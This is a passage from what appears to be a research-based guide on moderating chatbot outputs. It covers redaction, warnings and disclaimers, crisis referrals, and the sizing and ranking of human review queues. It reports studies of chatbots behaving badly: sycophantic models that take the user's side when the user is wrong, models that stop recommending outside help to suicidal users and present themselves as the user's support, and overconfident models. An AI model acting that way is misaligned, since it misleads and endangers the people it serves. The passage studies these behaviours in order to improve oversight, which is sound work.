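After Presidio's masking, at least one set-up still identified 85.3% of the interviewees. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a span of years. False details worked better, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription mistakes. False details also make the text untrue, which rules them out for most answers that a user will rely on.

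These percentages don't apply to the general public, because all the interviewees had put a good deal about themselves online and a model had already solved all 143 interviews. For an operator, the finding is most worrying for long conversations about someone's work or life, since a short answer with a masked account number contains far less to search for.

Readers can also infer a sensitive fact without knowing who the person is. Walia and colleagues simulated the redactions that California requires, then tested whether a model could still distinguish cases with non-White suspects from cases with White suspects in the same county. Given one of each, it picked out the one with the non-White suspect about 70% of the time, compared with 82% for the full reports and 50% for guessing. Removing locations and further physical descriptions lowered this to 63%.

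### When another program reads the masked text

A person who sees "{EMAIL}" in an answer understands that something is missing, but a program may try to send a message to it. For this reason, Warlock.js, a toolkit for building AI agents, allows redaction only in the model's replies. According to its *Guardrails* page, when a rule would redact the instructions an agent sends to a tool, Warlock.js blocks them instead, because silently rewriting them could have unpredictable effects. *ToolMinimize* (2026) proposes a finer method, which checks each field of the instructions and removes personal data the tool doesn't need. A booking tool, for example, needs a name and a date but not the customer's diagnosis.

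Masking can also damage code. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may mistake hashes (strings that programs use to check files) and sample passwords for real secrets. If a label replaces a hash in a script, the script may stop running or reject a valid file. Operators can reduce the damage by masking only values and then checking that the code still parses. The *RAGAL* assistant's masking left the structure of its database queries intact.

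Restoring the original details after a model has worked on masked text adds another source of errors, since models sometimes alter labels, drop them or invent new ones. Beskorovainyi had two small models write summaries and letters from masked documents. Across 760 answers in English, his software failed to restore one label correctly. In Russian, where names change form with grammar, about a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrongly restored name. One of the models also invented labels, such as a second organisation in a letter that concerned only one. An invented label matches no original detail, so the software cannot replace it and it stays in the finished text.

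Streaming can split a detail in two. If a guardrail checks 50 characters at a time, "d.reed@" may arrive at the end of one piece and "example.com" at the start of the next, and neither half looks like an email address. A label that is due to be replaced with the original detail can be split the same way. Holding back the end of each piece until the next one arrives solves this but adds a short delay. Beskorovainyi used a similar method for long documents, giving one detector 1,200-character windows that overlapped by 200.

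### What human readers of logs should see

Operators also redact the logs that reviewers read. OpenAI warns in its model card that too much redaction can remove context reviewers need. If a log reads "I know where {NAME} lives, and on {DATE} it ends," the reviewer can't tell whether the name belongs to a former partner or a character in a novel, or whether the date is tomorrow or in 1987. Labels such as {FORMER_PARTNER} and "tomorrow" would be enough to judge the urgency. If the reviewer then has to contact someone, the operator can give them access to the original and log who opened it and why.

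Other readers need much less. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate possible replies, separately from its safety reviews. The contractors didn't see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that it first ran conversations through a version of Privacy Filter. But some of the prompts seen by 404 Media, Cox's outlet, still contained sensitive or personal information. Some also came with a "user memories summary" describing what the person had used ChatGPT for and sometimes where in the world they might live. OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

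The report gives no rate, so it doesn't show how often the filter failed. The sensitive details that remained were not necessarily all detection errors. The public version of Privacy Filter has no category for illness, debt or a failing marriage, so it could work as designed and leave all of them visible. A summary of someone's earlier conversations also supplies the kind of background that Wen and Li's models used to identify people. Contractors who rate the tone of a reply may need some of that background, but they seldom need to know where the user lives.

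### When the harm comes out with the words

Redaction suits an answer that would be acceptable without one separable detail, such as a password in a block of code or a private address in a summary. An operator can check whether an answer qualifies by removing the detail and asking whether anyone would still object to the rest. If an answer encourages a user to stop eating, removing the worst sentence leaves the encouragement in place. Removing one sentence also doesn't fix a dangerous procedure spread over several paragraphs. In that case, a partial answer, which rewrites the text instead of masking parts of it, is more likely to work.

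The gap left by redaction must also be hard to fill. In Jathanna's test, a model given text with typed labels in place of the original values recovered only 1.53% of them, which makes sense, since nobody can deduce an account number from the sentence around it. But a reader can look up a missing temperature in a well-known chemical process. Before relying on redaction for a category of harm, an operator can give a sample of redacted answers to a capable model with web search and count how many gaps it fills.

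The result also affects the thresholds. The earlier worked example assumed that redaction cuts the loss from a harmful answer from 100 points to 20. With the other losses unchanged and flagging left out, redaction is worth using only if it cuts that loss to below about 46 points. Otherwise, the operator should skip redaction and move directly from warning to blocking at a probability of harm of about 17%.

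## Warning: when a notice changes what users do

Unlike redaction, a warning leaves the harmful text in the answer. It reduces harm only if the user notices it, believes it and acts differently, such as by calling a pharmacist before taking a second dose. Experiments suggest that notices can change what people think of a chatbot without changing how they use its answers.

### Four kinds of notice

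| Notice | Example | How it could reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This chatbot can make mistakes", always on the screen | Makes the user more cautious about every answer |
| Notice on one answer | "Check this dose with a pharmacist", above an answer about medicines | Directs the user's attention to the detail most likely to do harm |
| Click-through screen | A page about the risk, which the user must dismiss to see the answer | Interrupts the user, who can reconsider or turn back |
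| Referral | The number of a crisis line | Puts the user in touch with someone who can do more than the chatbot |

A general disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it needs no classifier. A notice on a specific answer usually depends on a classifier, whose errors can leave the notice missing or put it on the wrong answer. A click-through screen also requires the check to finish before the answer appears. If the answer is streamed without buffering, an ordinary notice may appear after the user has read the passage it concerns. Models also write many disclaimers and referrals into their answers themselves.

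The wording of a notice has to suit the probability of harm. In the worked example on thresholds, warning had the lowest expected loss when that probability was between 3.2% and 9.1%, so more than nine in ten of the answers that carry a notice would be harmless. "This answer is dangerous" would therefore usually be false, whereas "Check this dose with a pharmacist" is good advice whether the dose is right or wrong.

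### Effects on belief

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a general disclaimer helps people recognise false answers. Its 419 participants rated 18 answers written by GPT-3.5, of which six were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained blatant ones. About half the participants saw a notice on every answer saying it might contain inaccurate information.

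| Answers | Average accuracy rating without the notice (1 to 5) | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The notice made people more doubtful of false answers but not of true ones, as an operator would want. The effects were small, with a partial eta squared (a measure of the share of variation an effect explains) of 0.012 for subtle fabrications and 0.022 for blatant ones. Participants disliked more of the false answers when they saw the notice but were just as willing to like or share them.

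The worked example assumed that a warning prevents 30% of the harm from a harmful answer. If the other penalties stay the same and the operator doesn't use flagging, warning is worth using only if it prevents more than about 13%. In the experiment, the notice reduced the share of ratings that failed to identify a blatant fabrication as inaccurate from 51.6% to 42.6%, a reduction of about 17%. For subtle fabrications the reduction was about 9%. Even if all the harm came from people who missed the error, a general disclaimer would be only just worthwhile for blatant errors and not worthwhile for subtle ones.

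Notices probably have less effect in ordinary use. The participants had to judge the accuracy of every answer, and two-thirds of the answers were false. Someone using a chatbot to plan a trip or fill in a form is thinking about the task and may never ask whether an answer is true. People also pay less attention to a notice they have seen many times.

### Effects on checking

A user who doubts an answer may still not check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw how uncertain the model was, shown as a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

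Participants checked less when they saw the diagram. The estimated rate of clicking links fell from 56% to 32%, and the rate of searching the web from 34% to 25%. The sizes of these drops are doubtful because another analysis in the paper gives much lower link-clicking rates for the same group. But participants also reported relying more on the AI, and one explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. A detailed display of doubt, it seems, can make people feel that someone has done the checking for them.

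The shaded words instead increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with no significant change in checking. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. These results are a reason to be cautious about showing a confidence score with each answer, especially since models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

Checking an answer doesn't necessarily stop users from relying on the chatbot either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but they could still rely on the chatbot even when they consulted other sources. Some asked the same chatbot to verify its answer.

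Notices that make checking easier look more promising than general warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false AI answers. Links to sources were associated with less reliance on incorrect answers, whereas explanations could increase reliance on both correct and incorrect ones. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions reviewed. The evidence for targeted notices is limited, partly because no study in the review compared how people respond to the same notice on different subjects.

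### Effects on reliance

Reliance means that an answer influences what the user decides. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, measured it in 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. One group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not significantly change how far students took the advice. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, ignoring the advice would not necessarily have been better, so the trial tests whether the warning changes behaviour, not whether it prevents errors.

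A much larger experiment tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no banner, some saw one stating only that the chatbot was AI, and others saw one warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. For some of those who saw the warning, the banner included a further sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

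The plain "AI" banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. But the warnings barely changed how convinced participants were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The explicit warnings may still have influenced those judgements. Participants' belief that they were right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These drops could be due to chance, but the ranges of uncertainty extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would be large enough to matter. Even so, an operator whose chatbot encourages users' worst decisions would do better to change the chatbot than to rely on a banner.

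Evidence on medical disclaimers is weaker. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 imaginary medical chats. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The survey can't isolate those effects because it didn't vary the disclaimers independently of the advice, and the wording differed between chats. It does show that inaccurate advice can be hard to recognize, since between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the chat, agreed that such advice was accurate.

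A disclaimer may not protect the operator much either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### How often models give medical disclaimers

AI models' answers to medical questions now rarely include a disclaimer that the model isn't a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

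*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) has the latest figures, from November 2026. It collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Only 11% of the answers contained a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor, or was not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one models gave one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%.

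The two studies asked different questions of different models, so the rise from 0.97% to 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers are returning. The measured rate depends heavily on how researchers ask and count. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health. For a model of the same name, Flathers and colleagues found rates of 4% to 24%, depending on whether the question came from a clinician, a carer or a patient.

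Advice to see a professional is still common. It appeared in 85% of the answers in *Curbside Chatbots*, and in 95% of those to patients and carers. The true rate may be lower, because human coders found such advice in 74% of a sample in which the automated judge found it in 85%. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) found it in 97% of 908 answers from four models in July 2025. Sharma and colleagues didn't count such advice as a disclaimer, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies.

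Restoring a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" to every medical answer, as Sharma and colleagues want, would probably do little, given the experiments on general warnings. Advice that changes with the danger is more useful, and all four models in Reis's study recommended help more strongly for urgent symptoms. If nearly every answer recommends a doctor, users need those differences in wording to tell a routine suggestion from an emergency.

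### What labels on social media add

Researchers have studied labels on false news for longer than notices on AI answers. *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023) reviews earlier work and reports that specific labels such as "rated false" work better than general ones such as "disputed", and that the effects of labels generally fade with time. Labels credited to fact-checkers, algorithms or other users can reduce belief by similar amounts. Results on sharing are less consistent. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes one experiment in which people were no less willing to share headlines rated false, and another in which "disputed" labels made people less willing to share.

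Labels can also affect items that don't have them. In another experiment described there, labels made people less likely to believe and share labelled false headlines, but more likely to believe and share unlabelled ones. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, because people seem to assume that an unlabelled item has passed a check. Labelling some verified items as true reduced the effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which efforts to reduce belief in misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

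Some of this probably applies to private chats. If an operator puts notices only on detected answers, users may assume the rest are safe. In the invented service, that assumption is partly reasonable, since only about 1 in 20,000 undetected answers is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all answers. But this holds only for the harms the classifier covers. An answer that has passed a check for violence may still give the wrong dose of paracetamol, and the user can't tell which checks it went through.

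The social media remedy of marking verified content as true doesn't transfer easily, since an operator can't verify millions of new answers. A label on a news story usually reflects a judgement about a particular claim by someone other than its author. In a chat, the same company supplies both the answer and the warning, and the user asked for the answer. Findings about sharing also matter less in a chat, because a private answer can do harm without anyone sharing it.

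Copied text is an exception. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* also describes research in which people who had seen a false headline labelled as disputed later found it more believable without the label. A chatbot's answer similarly loses its notice when the user copies it into an email. If people are likely to copy an answer, such as a draft leaflet, the operator could have the model put the caution in the text itself.

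### When a user declines a referral

A referral can't help if the user refuses it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, run in September 2026. In each conversation, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had refused ten times, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

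Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely after the first refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The table covers all 17 chatbots.

| Chatbots | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about the user's safety | Conversations that returned to the referral after the change of subject |
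|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 89% to 99% | 2% to 11% | 82% to 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Sol | 21% to 66% | 97% to 99% | 55% to 89% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13% | 95% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 50% | 5% |
| ChatGPT's default model, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% to 1% | 80% to 98% | 1% to 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 0% | 91% to 100% | 35% to 76% |

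The researchers could compare consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version stopped sooner in every case. Chatbots continued through an average of 4.27 refusals when the user disclosed an intention to act, only a little more than the average of 3.01 when the user disclosed a passive wish to be dead.

Persistence alone is a poor basis for ranking the chatbots. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated the referral but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in every reply after a refusal but rarely recommended anyone else. The chatbots that stopped urging outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make it harder for the user to turn to other people. When the chatbots urged outside help, they asked what was stopping the user from seeking it in only 2% of replies, though someone who fears the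 cost or had a bad experience with a hospital may need to discuss that first.

No people took part in the study, so it measures what chatbots do and can't show whether referrals work or how often to repeat them. Nepal and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people who saw crisis-line information while searching online about suicide didn't call the line. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add, and they scripted the refusals, which real users would vary. But an operator can't treat a successful first referral as the end of its responsibility. The Raine case, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, also raises this issue. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Laws and safety frameworks don't yet specify what a chatbot should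 do when the user refuses a referral.

### When a warning is the right choice

Warning makes sense when the user is the person at risk, can judge the notice and has a safer option. For example, if a user asks about taking two cold remedies together, the notice can warn that both may contain paracetamol and suggest comparing the labels or asking a pharmacist. A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't show the user what to check.

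The person at risk is often someone other than the user, such as a former partner the user wants to frighten, and that person never sees the notice. When an agent passes text to another program, there may be no human reader. In both cases, the operator needs an action that removes or withholds the harmful text.

Other users are at risk themselves but are poor judges of the chatbot's answers. Someone a chatbot has just flattered may accept that it flatters people and still feel that it was right this time. People with more severe symptoms of mental illness tend to be less willing to seek help, so a warning may work worst for those in most danger. An operator can still refer them to help, but should not deliver a harmful answer on the assumption that they will follow the referral.

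A warning is least effective against a user who wants to cause harm. Such a user may see a warning on instructions for making a poison only as confirmation that the instructions are worth having.

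## Flagging: how to size and order a review queue

A flag depends on a reviewer opening it in time, unlike a warning, which leaves the user to deal with a harmful answer. In the worked example on thresholds, flagging was worth using only at review rates above 31%, so an operator should work out how many flags its reviewers can handle before deciding to flag anything.

### How many reviewers

Suppose the invented service flags all 10,940 outputs that its classifier detects each day, and each takes one minute to review. A reviewer with seven working hours handles 420 cases a day, so the service needs 27 reviewers on duty. To have 27 at work every day of the week, it must employ about 38 people on five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

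The one-minute figure deserves the most suspicion. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan its human moderation. Facebook's reviewers took from a few seconds to many minutes per case, and their productive hours often fell short of their working hours. If long conversations raise the average review time to two minutes, the service needs 53 reviewers.

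Ten reviewers can handle at most 4,200 of the 10,940 flags that arrive each day, or about 38%. The other 6,740 join the backlog. After 30 days the backlog holds about 202,000 flags, which would take the whole team 48 days to clear even if no new ones arrived.

### Why a fully occupied team falls behind

A team that can handle only the average of 10,940 flags a day will fall behind, because reviewers can't save spare hours from quiet days, while unreviewed flags from busy days carry over. If the daily number of flags varies at random with a standard deviation of 5%, the average backlog grows from zero to about 4,000 flags after 100 days and 8,400 after 400, and it keeps growing. With 27 reviewers, who can handle 400 more flags than arrive on an average day, the average overnight backlog stays at about 140.

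Makhijani and colleagues used real staffing data to simulate moving one queue of work to reviewers in Texas. In the simulation, the Texas team's workload rose by 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours out of 1,660 available, but the average time from a case's arrival to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343, or about 22 minutes. The 27 reviewers in the invented service would be busy 96.5% of the time, almost the same as the Texas team before the change, so they would have little room for a surge.

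Facebook used a simulator, QUEST, because the standard queueing formulas assume steady arrivals and enough staff, and it had neither. QUEST replays past cases along with reviewers' schedules and skills, so managers can test a change before they hire or retrain anyone. A smaller operator can do something similar with a month of logs. It should simulate the queue hour by hour as well as day by day, since a team that is large enough on average may have too few people on shift when most of the flags arrive.

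### Which flag to open first

Opening the oldest flag first works very badly in an overloaded queue, although it is simple and seems fair. With ten reviewers, a flag that arrives at the end of the first day waits 1.6 days, and one that arrives after 30 days waits 48. Soon the team opens every flag too late, even though it still opens 4,200 a day.

If the reviewers instead pick at random from the day's new flags, they find about 365 of the 950 harmful outputs. If they rank flags by classifier score, and the ranking puts 90% of the harmful outputs in the first 4,200 flags, the same ten people find 855. Finding that many without ranking would take 24 reviewers.

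The 90% is an assumption, and an operator has to measure its own figure. A guard whose scores are nearly all zero or one, like the reasoning guard described earlier, can hardly rank its detections. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways to choose which of a language model's financial answers people should check. When staff could check 20% of the answers, choosing them with a small classifier that read the model's internal activity caught more of the errors than using the model's own estimate of whether it was right. The difference was 7.5 percentage points for one model and 12 for another. For a third model, the classifier did no better than a combination of signals from the model's output.

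A score also measures only how likely harm is. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), Facebook no longer reviews reports simply in the order they arrive. It now ranks content by severity, by how fast people are sharing it and by how likely it is to break the rules. For a chatbot's answers, the time left to act matters too. The invented flags below are sorted by score.

| Flagged answer | Probability of harm | Harm in points | Share a reviewer can still prevent | Minutes to review | Points saved per minute |
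|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a customer-service chat | 60% | 5 | 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Threat to a former partner, written five days ago | 50% | 40 | 5% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong dose of a medicine the user will take tonight | 30% | 40 | 50% | 1 | 6.0 |
| Encouragement of self-harm, user still online | 15% | 100 | 50% | 3 | 2.5 |

It is best to open the self-harm case first, because that user is online and may leave at any moment, and then the wrong dose, which can safely wait an hour. Ranking by score would put the insult first, ranking by age would put the threat first, and ranking by the last column would put the wrong dose first. The harm column should also count everyone the text will reach, so the same wrong dose in a leaflet for 5,000 patients belongs at the top.

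Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar formula, which multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer can fix it and how much it matters, then divides by the cost of review. Their benchmark has 720 answers, half of them wrong, and reviewers can check 144. Nearly all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by the formula. But the available evidence could correct only about 43 of the answers chosen by risk, compared with 102 of those chosen by the formula.

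### What a ranking leaves unread

Despite this gain, Park and colleagues' formula left more of the serious errors unreviewed than ranking by risk did, because serious errors were often hard to fix. In the run that they broke down by error type, reviewers saw none of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. The errors were also artificial, and the researchers themselves chose the values behind the fixability scores. When they raised those values by 0.2, the formula's advantage disappeared.

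Reviewers may never see a type of output that always ranks low, so nobody discovers that its scores are too low. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives an example with text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers keep working on text. The system never gets a label for a video and leaves all the videos up.

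An operator can guard against this by having reviewers read a random sample of the flags that would otherwise go unread. In the invented service, 5% of the reviewers' time would cover 210 of these flags a day. Only about three would be harmful outputs, but a month of reviews would produce about 6,300 labels, enough to notice a category that the ranking has been getting wrong.

Makhijani and colleagues describe two other safeguards. One raises a case's priority the longer it waits, so fewer cases miss their deadlines, but urgent cases are reviewed more slowly. The other guarantees each group of queues a share of reviewers' time, such as 60% for one group and 40% for another. In their simulations, working strictly in order of importance prevented more harm than fixed shares when reviewers were scarce, but less when capacity was higher.

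### Deciding what should join the queue

All of this assumes that every detection joins the queue. Lykouris and Weng's method chooses which posts to queue by balancing three losses. The first is misclassification loss, which arises when the system misjudges whether a type of post is usually harmful and so keeps or removes the wrong posts. The second arises because, even when the system is right about the type, an unreviewed post may be an exception, such as a harmless video among mostly harmful ones. The third is the harm that continues while posts wait for review.

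When a post arrives, the system keeps it up or takes it down according to what is usual for its type. It then estimates how much loss a review could prevent over the time the post would stay visible, and multiplies that estimate by a constant. The post joins the review queue only if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of that type already waiting. When a reviewer is free, the system picks the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type, and sends the reviewer its oldest post. The version that learns as it goes also reserves one priority place for a post of a type for which its estimates are still uncertain.

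Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on how much worse this method does than an idealised plan with the same reviewing capacity and no losses from waiting. The limit grows with the square root of the time posts stay visible. If posts stay up 100 times as long, the limit rises about tenfold, whereas the extra loss from using only AI, sending everything to people or applying a fixed threshold can rise a hundredfold. The learning version comes close to the same guarantee after running long enough.

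The highest-scoring outputs aren't always worth reviewing. In the example, removing every video automatically would be right 95% of the time, so a review adds little. Automatically removing or keeping all the text posts would be wrong half the time. An operator that can block automatically should therefore consider blocking the outputs it is nearly sure are violations and sending the doubtful ones to reviewers. An operator that delivers everything it flags has more reason to review the highest-scoring outputs first.

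*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models, using a system that either delivers an answer or holds it for an expert. The best rule holds an answer when the expected harm from an error outweighs the burden of the review plus the extra waiting it causes for later cases. As the backlog grows, the system should hold only the less reliable answers, so a fixed threshold will hold too many answers when the backlog is long and too few when it is short.

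The system learns how reliable the model is only from the answers that experts review. If a few early reviews go well by chance, it may start delivering all similar answers without review and never collect the reviews that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system use a low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. They measured the model's confidence by how often 20 attempts at a question agreed. On medical exam questions, this agreement barely predicted whether an answer was right. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and another 68%. Treating that confidence as a true probability led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best learning method.

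### When reviewers are wrong

Both theories assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that a reviewer recognises 90% of harmful outputs and 95% of harmless ones. Of the 4,200 flags at the top of the ranking, the team correctly acts on about 770 and wrongly acts on 167. If the team opens flags at random, it correctly acts on 328 and wrongly acts on 192, so more than a third of its actions are mistakes. Ranking therefore leads the team to act on more outputs and makes each action more likely to be correct, though the benefit would shrink if reviewers began to uphold flags just because they ranked highly.

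Requiring a second review before any action would take about two more reviewers. If the first and second reviewers' mistakes were independent, this would cut wrongful actions from 167 to about eight, but it would also let through 77 harmful outputs that the first reviewer had caught. A second review makes sense before suspending an account, but less so before offering a user help.

Reviewers normally disagree on some cases. Two people who each recognise 90% of harmful outputs, and err independently, give the same verdict on only 82% of them. The way reviewers label cases can also change over time. In a report quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta attributed increases in its measured rates of nudity, graphic violence and bullying largely to better reviewer training and new workflows, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples.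 An operator that sees measured harm rise after retraining its reviewers should have them relabel some old cases before concluding that the chatbot's outputs have become more harmful.

### Models that sort cases for people

Bachar and colleagues, whose prices for errors and reviews appeared earlier, trained a second model to predict when a moderation model was wrong. With GPT-4o mini moderating English text, the second model sent 148 cases to human reviewers, while the best simple measure of the moderator's confidence sent 331. Total costs were $38 with the second model and $132 with the simple measure. Accepting every moderation decision without review would have cost $127, less than using the simple measure.

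The results were less consistent on videos in 12 languages, where the second model saved nothing with the three open models tested. The second model also needs labelled examples for training. An easier option in the same paper is to let the moderator label a case as lacking evidence or not covered by the policy. Senior reviewers can take the cases that lack evidence, while policy writers fix the gaps, which should prevent similar cases from reaching the queue.

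Models can also speed up each review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes systems that show the reviewer the relevant rule and how it might apply, leaving the hard cases to human judgement. If this cut the average review time in the invented service from 60 seconds to 45, ten reviewers could handle 5,600 flags a day. The operator should check that reviewers aren't simply accepting the model's explanation, for instance by giving them some cases without one.

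### When there are more flags than reviewers can handle

An operator that can't hire enough reviewers has five main options. The table applies them to the invented service. The success rates for grouping and for the second model are also invented.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold so that about 4,000 outputs a day qualify | Ten reviewers can keep up | At least 95 more harmful outputs a day get no flag |
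| Expire flags after one day | The backlog stops growing | About 6,740 flags a day go unread, with 95 to 585 harmful outputs among them, depending on the order of review |
| Group flags by account | If 5,000 accounts produce the flags and each takes 1.5 minutes, 18 reviewers are enough | Reviewers read more of each person's conversations, and a single serious output may look minor |
| Use a second model to discard flags | If it removes 80% of the false positives and 5% of the correct detections, seven reviewers are enough | About 48 harmful outputs a day lose their flag |
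| Change the action | The chosen categories need no reviewers | More needless blocks, redactions or warnings |

Between late 2024 and early 2025, Meta raised its thresholds on a very large scale, requiring more confidence before removing posts. It also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and sometimes added further layers of review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* states that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while the amount of harmful content stayed about the same for most types of violation. The two exceptions were violent content and harassment, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Because Meta made several changes at once, nobody can tell how much the higher thresholds contributed.

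If flags expire, reviewers need an order other than oldest first. With a one-day limit, opening the oldest first means that nearly every flag they open will be almost a day old. The operator should also count expired flags separately from flags that reviewers dismissed, or thousands of unread outputs will appear in its records as harmless.

Grouping detections by user helps most when a few people cause many of them. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a system that scores patterns of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. A crime novelist can also trigger many detections, but one reviewer can settle them together and leave a note for next time. The operator still needs a separate route for single severe outputs, because someone in a crisis may trigger only one detection.

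A second model works best when its mistakes differ from the first one's. Meta uses language models to take posts out of review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rules, according to Engadget. It has since begun replacing reviewers with models trained on past human decisions. An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* complains that the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a quick change. Training on past decisions can also teach a model the reviewers' mistakes. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still make high-impact decisions, such as ruling on final appeals against disabled accounts.

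If the operator can't reach a useful review rate any other way, the right remedy is to switch from flagging to another action. Holding outputs until they are reviewed doesn't solve the problem, because with a 48-day backlog, a hold effectively blocks the output and leaves the user waiting for an answer.

### Public posts and private chats

Most of this research concerns social media, where a harmful post does more damage as more people see it, so reviewing it after an hour still prevents later views. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who sees it at once. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that human moderators therefore play no part when an AI system produces its text. Lykouris and Weng's guarantee also matters less for chatbots, because its advantage comes from posts that stay visible for a long time.

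Social media reviewers also get reports from users. Some of the Reddit moderators in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) review these reports before anything a machine has flagged. In a private chat, a user who wanted the harmful answer has no reason to report it, and the person it might hurt never sees it. The operator therefore depends almost entirely on its classifier, and complaints won't reveal what the classifier misses.

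Reviewing chats also intrudes on people more than reviewing public posts does, because users may have told the chatbot things they would never post. If the ten reviewers worked in random order, they would read about 3,835 harmless outputs a day, probably with some of the conversation around each. Under the better ranking, they would read only about four harmless outputs for each harmful one they found. Microsoft lets some customers with highly confidential data apply to opt out of human review of their prompts and outputs, but warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. The operator of such a service can't flag outputs for human review, so it has to rely on actions software can carry out alone.

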